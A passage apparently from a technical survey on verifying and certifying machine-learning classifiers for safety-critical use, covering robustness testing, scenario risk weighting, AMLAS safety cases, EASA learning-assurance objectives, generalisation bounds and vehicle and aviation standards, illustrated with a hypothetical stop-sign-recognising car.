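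The tester also has to decide which distribution to draw the random changes from. The classifier might get the third image wrong on 40% of changes to independent pixels and on 2% of realistic camera movements. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate for cases where nobody knows the right distribution. Checking a small tolerance also takes many random changes. By the 3/*n* rule, a tolerance of one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 per image, with no errors.

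### Learned perturbation sets

A perturbation set does not have to consist of small changes to pixels. Wong and Kolter proposed in 2020 that developers learn the set from examples, and Haoze Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2023) combined this with verification in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*. For the stop-sign car, the approach could work as follows:

1. Collect photographs of signs in clear and rainy conditions.
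2. Train a generator, a network *g*(*x*, *z*) that turns a clear photograph *x* into a rainy one. The short list of numbers *z* controls how the rain looks.
3. Define *P*(*x*) as all the images that the generator can produce from *x* when *z* stays within a chosen distance of a typical value.
4. Feed the generator's output into the classifier, and treat the two as one large network with *z* as its input.
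5. Ask a verifier to prove that the margin *m*(*g*(*x*, *z*), *y*) is positive for every permitted *z*.

The National Academies committee calls this work promising, because simple changes to pixels often can't describe a shift such as a change in the weather. Kaulen and colleagues describe a small example from the 2025 verification competition. Its generator slants handwritten digits, and another network supplies the typical slant for each digit. The joined networks have up to 855,000 parameters and take 792 inputs, 784 for the digit's pixels and eight for the slant.

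With so few numbers to vary, a verifier can check large changes to an image without treating every pixel separately. In another of the competition's benchmarks, a generator draws what an aircraft's camera would record on a taxiway, using only the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for the surroundings. The image then goes to a steering network, so the verifier can work with four inputs and still cover changes to every pixel.

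But the proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. If developers train it only on rain in daylight, it may be unable to draw headlights reflecting off a wet sign. It could also draw some signs so badly that "stop sign" is no longer the right answer. Developers can check for gaps by holding back some real photographs and searching for values of *z* that reproduce them. The proof leaves out at least the conditions in the photographs that the generator can't reproduce. This check can't reveal a gap for weather that nobody has photographed.

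Muthukumar and colleagues build a perturbation set without a generator. They take the directions from a photograph to training images of other classes and measure how far a change goes in any of them. Suppose a stop sign turns into a speed-limit sign after a change of size 10 in one direction. A change of size 8 in that direction has a threat of 8/10, or 0.8. Heavy blur might be a change of size 40 but go only 2 in that direction, which gives it a threat of 2/10, or 0.2. If the limit on threat is 0.5, the classifier must withstand the blur but not the change of size 8.

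This puts attacks and large corruptions in the same set, and the researchers adapted AutoAttack to search it. However, the directions come from the training images, so if a class is missing from those images, the measure can't detect a change that turns a stop sign into a member of that class.

### Scenarios with a harm attached

The National Academies committee proposes that developers keep the risk tolerable over a range of scenario frequencies. This approach could combine the three kinds of test, but the committee presents it as a research task and does not give a finished test procedure. None of the benchmarks above follows this approach, and the committee notes that few public data sets exist for safety-critical systems.

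If *q*(*c*) is the probability of scenario *c*, *h*(*c*) is the harm from a failure in it and *e*(*c*) is the failure rate, the requirement is

max over permitted *q* of Σ *q*(*c*) · *h*(*c*) · *e*(*c*) ≤ tolerated risk

This is distributionally robust risk with harm as the loss and a limit on frequencies. Each failure rate can come from a different kind of test. The following example uses invented numbers for the stop-sign car. A failure is a whole approach on which the car misses the sign, and an average miss has a harm of 1.

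| Scenario | Source of the failure rate | Failure rate | Harm | Share of approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent sign, clear weather | Ordinary test drives | 0.1% | 1 | The rest |
| Permanent sign, fog | Corruption test, checked in real fog | 2% | 1 | 1–10% |
| Folding sign at roadworks | New recordings | 5% | 3 | 0.1–2% |
| Sign with a hostile sticker | Attack search | 60% | 5 | 0–0.01% |

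Folding signs have a higher harm because people may be working in the road, and stickers do because an attacker would probably choose a busy junction. The risk is 1.3 units of harm per 1,000 approaches with the lowest shares of fog, folding signs and stickers, and 6.2 with the highest. If the tolerance were 5, the car would pass in a region with little fog and few roadworks but fail the requirement as a whole.

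The calculation also shows where to improve the car. At the highest shares, folding signs make up only 2% of approaches but contribute 3.0 of the 6.2 units. Halving the failure rate on folding signs would lower the total to 4.7, while halving the failure rate in clear weather would lower it by less than half a unit.

The committee suggests that a system may need to adapt to the frequency of the scenarios as it operates. For example, a car that detects fog could slow down, which would reduce both the failure rate and the harm. The tester would then have to test the whole car in each scenario, because testing the classifier alone would miss the effect of the lower speed.

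### Attackers have no fixed frequency

A carmaker can measure at least roughly how often fog and roadworks occur, but the frequency of attacks depends on what people decide to do. Somebody who discovers a sticker that fools the classifier can publish the design, so ten years without an attack are poor evidence that there will be none in the eleventh. If the share of signs with stickers rose from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the highest risk in the example would rise from 6.2 to 35.9 with no change to the car.

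Attackers can also choose the scenario. If a sticker works best in fog, they can put it up where fog is common, so a failure rate measured in clear weather is too low. Testers would have to attack the classifier within each of the other scenarios, much as *OODRobustBench* attacks images from shifted data sets.

The 60% may also be lower than the true failure rate, because an attack search can miss harmful stickers. Trials in the other scenarios give upper limits, so combining them with the 60% gives a total that is neither an estimate nor an upper limit. Only a proof would give an upper limit for attacks, and verifiers can't yet produce such a proof for realistic stickers on a full-size camera image.

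A more defensible approach is to leave attacks out of the sum and give them their own requirement. The carmaker could require that the car miss no more than 5% of signs with the most effective sticker its testers can find. Security specialists would then judge how likely an attack is and whether 5% is acceptable. This is less elegant than a single number, but it keeps guesses about attackers' behaviour out of the sum.

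### What a total can hide

Suppose new training reduces the failure rate in fog from 2% to 0.5% but raises it for folding signs from 5% to 7.5%. At the highest shares, the risk from fog falls by 1.5 units and the risk from folding signs rises by 1.5. The total is still 6.2, but the car has become safer for drivers in fog and more dangerous for road workers. The harm values contain a similar hidden judgment, because somebody has to decide how many damaged cars are as bad as one injured worker.

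Averages over attacks have the same weakness. In *MultiRobustBench* (2023), Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended networks against 180 attacks (nine types at 20 strengths each). Defences had made progress on average, but under the worst attack every network did worse than random guessing. The average alone would have hidden this failure, although its size depends partly on how strong the strongest attacks were, since a large enough change to the input defeats any classifier.

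A table of failure rates can omit how well a monitor would detect the failures. Some of the training methods that Sournac and colleagues compared raise robust accuracy but weaken the link between uncertainty and errors. A car with a monitor that relies on uncertainty could therefore become less safe, because the monitor would miss more of the remaining errors.

The National Academies committee acknowledges that both research and practice fall short in understanding trade-offs between qualities. It cites as a model HELM, an evaluation of language models that reports accuracy, robustness and five other qualities separately and shows how they correlate. The equivalent for the stop-sign car would be to publish every row of the scenario table and set a limit for each row as well as for the total.

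### Conditions missing from the list

A longer list of scenarios covers more conditions but requires much more testing. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) points out that most benchmarks cover many types of shift without comparing different degrees of each. Light and dense fog may need to be separate scenarios, and so may combinations such as a folding sign in fog. Fifteen corruptions at five severities, with two kinds of sign and stickers present or absent, make 300 scenarios. To show that the failure rate is below 0.1% in each, a tester would need about 900,000 approaches in total without a miss. Simulation could supply many of them, if the simulated fog and signs are realistic enough.

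A range of probabilities cannot make up for a missing scenario. Taori and colleagues similarly note that solving all of their natural shifts would still leave others. An engineer could add a row for unforeseen conditions and assume that the car misses every sign in those conditions. If they made up 0.1% of approaches, with a harm of 1, they would raise the risk by one unit per 1,000 approaches.

The 0.1% figure has to be estimated. The National Academies committee asks whether there is a method for estimating how many classes of object are missing from the training data. The Good–Turing estimate is a partial answer, based on the number of conditions that appear exactly once in a record. If 30,000 recorded approaches include 30 such conditions, about 30/30,000 = 0.1% of further approaches on the same roads will involve a condition not in the record. The estimate depends on how finely the engineer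 divides up the conditions. It also assumes that the roads stay the same, so it can't allow for a sign design that a highway authority introduces next year.

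## Safety arguments and certification rules

A carmaker that has tested its classifier ends up with very different kinds of results, such as a robust accuracy, a few proofs, an error rate in fog and a record of test drives. A safety case joins them into a structured argument that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use. Each step has a claim, some evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim:

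- Claim: the classifier misses fewer than one stop sign in 1,000.
- Evidence: it recognised the sign on all of 3,000 recorded approaches.
- Argument: a classifier that missed one sign in 1,000 would pass this test only 5% of the time, and the recordings represent the roads where the car will drive.

Most of the doubt in this safety argument is about whether the test recordings support its conclusion. The recordings may come from sunnier roads than the roads customers drive on, or 50 of them may show the same sign and so not count as 50 independent tests.

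Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and smaller claims branching down to the evidence. The tree makes missing steps easier to see, but it can't show whether a claim is true. Doubts about the smaller claims also accumulate. If the main claim depends on six others and a reviewer is 95% sure of each, the probability that all six hold could be as low as 70%.

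### A short safety case for the stop-sign car

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, provides reusable argument patterns and a six-stage process for collecting the evidence. Developers don't have to follow it. The full process produces 34 documents and other items of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*.

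In a simplified safety argument with invented numbers, a carmaker tolerates one missed stop sign in 10,000 approaches. It expects the car's map of known stop signs to catch nine out of ten signs that the classifier misses, so the classifier may miss one in 1,000.

| AMLAS stage | Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The hazard is under control if the classifier misses at most one sign in 1,000 | Hazard analysis, checks of the map | The map and the classifier may miss the same signs |
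| 2. Safety requirements | A classifier that meets certain limits on accuracy and robustness will miss at most one sign in 1,000 | Simulated approaches with errors added | Real errors may come in longer runs |
| 3. Data | The photographs cover the operational design domain | Counts by sign type, weather and distance | The list of sign types may be incomplete |
| 4. Model learning | Training produced a suitable network | Training records, comparisons with other designs | The network may rely on junctions instead of signs |
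| 5. Model verification | The network meets the limits | Attacks, corruption tests, proofs, 3,000 approaches without a miss | Attacks can miss harmful images, and proofs cover only small changes |
| 6. Deployment | The network works in the car as it did in the tests | Runs on the car's computer, test drives | Roads and signs change after the sale |

The weakest step in the safety argument is inferring that the hazard is controlled because the model is robust. Stages 3 to 5 of AMLAS produce most of the evidence, all of it about the network. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS always bases its safety requirements on the model's performance and robustness. Developers need requirements they can measure, but a car may still run stop signs even if its network meets all of them.

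Suppose the classifier meets its target and misses 100 signs in 100,000 approaches. If the map catches 90 of them, ten are left, which is the most the carmaker tolerates. But if 50 of the 100 are folding signs, which are not on the map, and the map catches 90% of the other 50, it catches only 45. The car then misses 55 signs, more than five times the limit, even though every claim about the network is true.

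SMIRK's safety case has a gap at the same point, because its developers did not derive their accuracy target from a tolerable risk. A carmaker can avoid much of this weak step by testing the whole car. By the 3/*n* rule, 30,000 approaches without a miss would support the main claim directly, at least for the conditions of those drives. The carmaker would still need the evidence about the network to cover attacks and conditions too rare to appear in the drives.

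### EASA's W-shaped process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written some of the most detailed guidance on the evidence a regulator should expect for a learned component. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024) sets objectives for "learning assurance", the planned work that gives a regulator confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process.

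Conventional aircraft development follows a V. Engineers work down from the system's requirements to its parts, then back up through tests of the parts to tests of the whole. EASA adds a second V for the learned component, which makes a W:

1. Write requirements for the component and define its operational design domain.
2. Collect data, check that they are complete and representative, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
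3. Train the network and evaluate it on the test set, which must share no data points with the other two.
4. Convert the trained network into software for the aircraft's computer, and check that its behaviour has not changed.
5. Install the software and test it against the requirements.

If developers change the data or the training in response to test results, they may need a new test set, because the old one has influenced the design. For step 4, developers have to state how far the outputs of the installed network may differ from those of the trained one. They would have to deal with rounding errors at this step.

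EASA does not accept networks that keep learning in service. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that it will also initially reject learned components at the two strictest design assurance levels, A and B. The runway sign classifier, whose developers argued for level C, would fall just within this limit.

### The objectives and the evidence they accept

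These are the main objectives on generalisation and robustness in Issue 02:

| Objective | Wording | Evidence that EASA anticipates | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-02 | Record requirements for "model robustness and stability metrics and acceptable levels" | Planning documents | The metrics and the levels, which the applicant chooses |
| LM-04 | "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds" | Statistical learning theory, or a large test set | How tight the bounds must be |
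| LM-12 | Document "the verification of the stability of the trained model" | Tests with normal inputs, edge cases and sensor noise | The number of tests and the pass mark |
| LM-13 | Document "the verification of the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions" | Tests with snow and fog, unfamiliar inputs and adversarial examples, possibly formal methods | The type and strength of attack, and the pass mark |
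| LM-14 | "verify the anticipated generalisation bounds using the test data set" | A record that the bounds held | The detailed method |

LM-13 covers attacks, corruptions and unfamiliar data in one objective, but EASA does not ask for a combined score or explain how to weigh the results against each other. Applicants also have to choose their own methods. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) says that how to meet the objectives is an open question, because EASA does not specify the tools or processes.

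EASA considers formal methods promising for LM-13 but finds that, in current research, they appear "limited to local evaluations". It suggests using them to find adversarial examples to add to the training data.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* argues that statistical testing alone can't satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite test set covers every input. Covering every input is a reasonable standard for the paper's collision-avoidance systems, which have a table of correct answers, but no method can meet it for camera images. EASA seems to accept this. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the next issue of EASA's concept paper, the agency aims to limit and manage uncertainty instead of eliminating it.

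### Calculating a generalisation bound

The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's error rate on its training data and its error rate in use. As an example of a bound on this gap, EASA gives a formula from statistical learning theory:

gap < √( (*d* · ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *N* )

*N* is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The VC dimension *d* measures how complicated a pattern the type of model can fit. With 100,000 examples, *d* = 10 and δ = 5%, the gap is below 3.2 percentage points. A small sign classifier with a million parameters might have a VC dimension of a million or more. With a million photographs, its bound would be 83 points, which is useless. Reducing the bound to 3.1 points would take about ten billion photographs.

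EASA acknowledges that error bounds for large networks are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of data, and suggests using a separate test set for now. With 10,000 independent test images, a standard formula gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured rate, regardless of network size. But both calculations assume that the images the network receives in operation come from the same source as the developers' data, so neither accounts for foreign signs or new cameras.

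EASA commissioned a two-year study, MLEAP, to find practical ways of meeting the agency's objectives. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out on three applications: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions. The final report, *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, May 2024), found that generalisation bounds could be precise for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones. Meeting objective LM-04 for a camera-image classifier therefore depends on the test set.

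The study also looked for ways to measure whether a data set is complete and representative. It identified more than fifteen factors that matter, but no tool isolated any of them, so experts still have to interpret the results. On robustness, Galibert and colleagues recommend combining methods:

- Statistical tests suit most of the properties they considered, but can only sample the possible inputs.
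- Formal methods give stronger results, mostly for small regions around individual inputs.
- Field trials and expert judgement give less confidence, and may be enough only for less critical uses.

MLEAP continued work from an earlier project, ForMuLA, in which EASA and Collins Aerospace assessed the benefits of formal methods (EASA, 2024). ForMuLA used the example of a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing. Such a network is much easier to verify than one that processes camera images.

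### When a tool needs approval of its own

Certification evidence often comes from software, which can have bugs. Tool qualification means showing that a program is reliable enough for regulators to accept its output. Under LM-03, applicants must state what credit they seek from their training software and qualify it accordingly.

EASA (2026) described its approach to AI-based tools in a paper for a conference of aviation directors. A tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently checks its output. If a safety-related activity relies on unchecked output, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. For example, a developer might use a second network to label test photographs. The labelling network may not need qualification if people check every label, but if they check only a sample, errors in the unchecked labels could hide the classifier's errors.

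The same reasoning applies to a formal verifier, even though it is not an AI tool. Several verifiers have produced false proofs, so the carmaker would have to qualify the verifier or use a separate program to check its proofs.

### The status of the aviation rules

The concept paper is guidance and is not legally binding. EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. It proposes general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, covering systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them under human oversight (Level 2). Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the specifications to individual areas of aviation.

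On 3 June 2026 EASA also released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments open until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3, in which a system may operate with nobody present. It also contains an idea that mefby describes as "net safety benefit". If applicants can show with good numerical evidence that a system makes flying safer overall, they could work to an assurance level one step lower, though never for the most catastrophic failures.

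In the US, the FAA works project by project. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to approve a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The approval would be at level D, the least strict. A joint American and European standard, ED-324/ARP6983, would give both regulators a common process. When Bezzecchi and colleagues described the draft, its first release was due in mid-2026 and covered only levels C and D.

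### Standards for vehicles and the AI Act

UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products whose third edition came out in 2023, is built around the safety case. According to the National Academies committee, it requires evidence and logical reasoning for every safety claim. The standard lists topics that a safety case must address, but sets no pass mark for a classifier. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the existing road-vehicle safety standards to AI components, from their requirements and data to monitoring after the sale. ISO can publish a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full international standard.

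ISO/IEC 24029 deals with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is a technical report that surveys methods. Part 2, which ISO/IEC (2023) published as a full standard, explains how to choose and apply formal methods. For example, a developer could try to prove that a classifier still recognises a car in a photograph after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. Part 2 leaves developers to decide how much robustness is enough. The ISO/IEC standards use "robustness" for both ordinary and adverse inputs, whereas EASA uses "stability" for ordinary inputs.

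Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity". Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and, where appropriate, protect the system against adversarial examples. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

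Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to the stop-sign car. For road vehicles and aircraft, the Act instead requires the EU to take the requirements for high-risk AI systems into account when it writes the rules for each industry.

### Process requirements or a numerical limit

None of these documents sets a maximum failure rate for a learned classifier. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, consider this the central flaw of current AI regulation, because a developer can complete every required step without showing that the risk is low. They propose that a public authority set an acceptable failure probability and a range of conditions. The developer would then use a statistical tool to show that the system stays below that probability. The value judgement about how much risk is acceptable would then be made publicly, instead of by applicants choosing their own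 "acceptable levels".

RoMA, a tool that estimates how often a classifier fails, can make the classifier seem safer than the test results justify. It makes random small changes to an input, records the classifier's highest confidence in a wrong class after each change, and fits a normal distribution to the results. Suppose that after 1,000 changes to a stop-sign image, this confidence averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a value above 0.50 counts as a failure. The failure threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so RoMA estimates a failure rate of about one in a billion. If none of the 1,000 changes caused a failure and we don't assume a normal distribution, we can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

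Levy and Perl say this assumption is the method's main limitation and report that real data do not always meet it. They also exclude deliberate attacks. On small collision-avoidance networks, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of exact calculations, but this is weak evidence that the method can measure very rare failures.

Defenders of process requirements can cite conventional aircraft software as a precedent. The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour applies to failures of the aircraft's systems, but DO-178C, the standard for their software, sets no failure rate. It requires stricter development and testing for more critical programs. Commercial aviation has become extremely safe under this arrangement. On this view, a regulator that required a failure rate nobody can measure would either block every application or receive figures based on doubtful assumptions.

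However, the aviation record is weaker support for learned components. DO-178C relies on written requirements that engineers can trace to the code, and a neural network has nothing comparable. Even in conventional software, engineers can follow a careful process and faithfully implement a dangerous requirement. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software followed its design, which let it push the aircraft's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. The FAA has a related concern that the draft ED-324/ARP6983 emphasises the development process too much and the evaluation of the finished network too little.

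The case against numerical limits is strongest at level A, where testing would take billions of hours, and much weaker at the levels that EASA is now willing to accept. Level C corresponds to "major" failures, for which the FAA's limit is 10⁻⁵ per hour. By the 3/*n* rule, a tester would need 300,000 hours without a failure to show that a network meets this limit. A hundred aircraft flying ten hours a day could log those hours in 300 days, with the network running in the background but not controlling the aircraft. For these less critical uses, regulators could require both a sound process and a measured failure rate.
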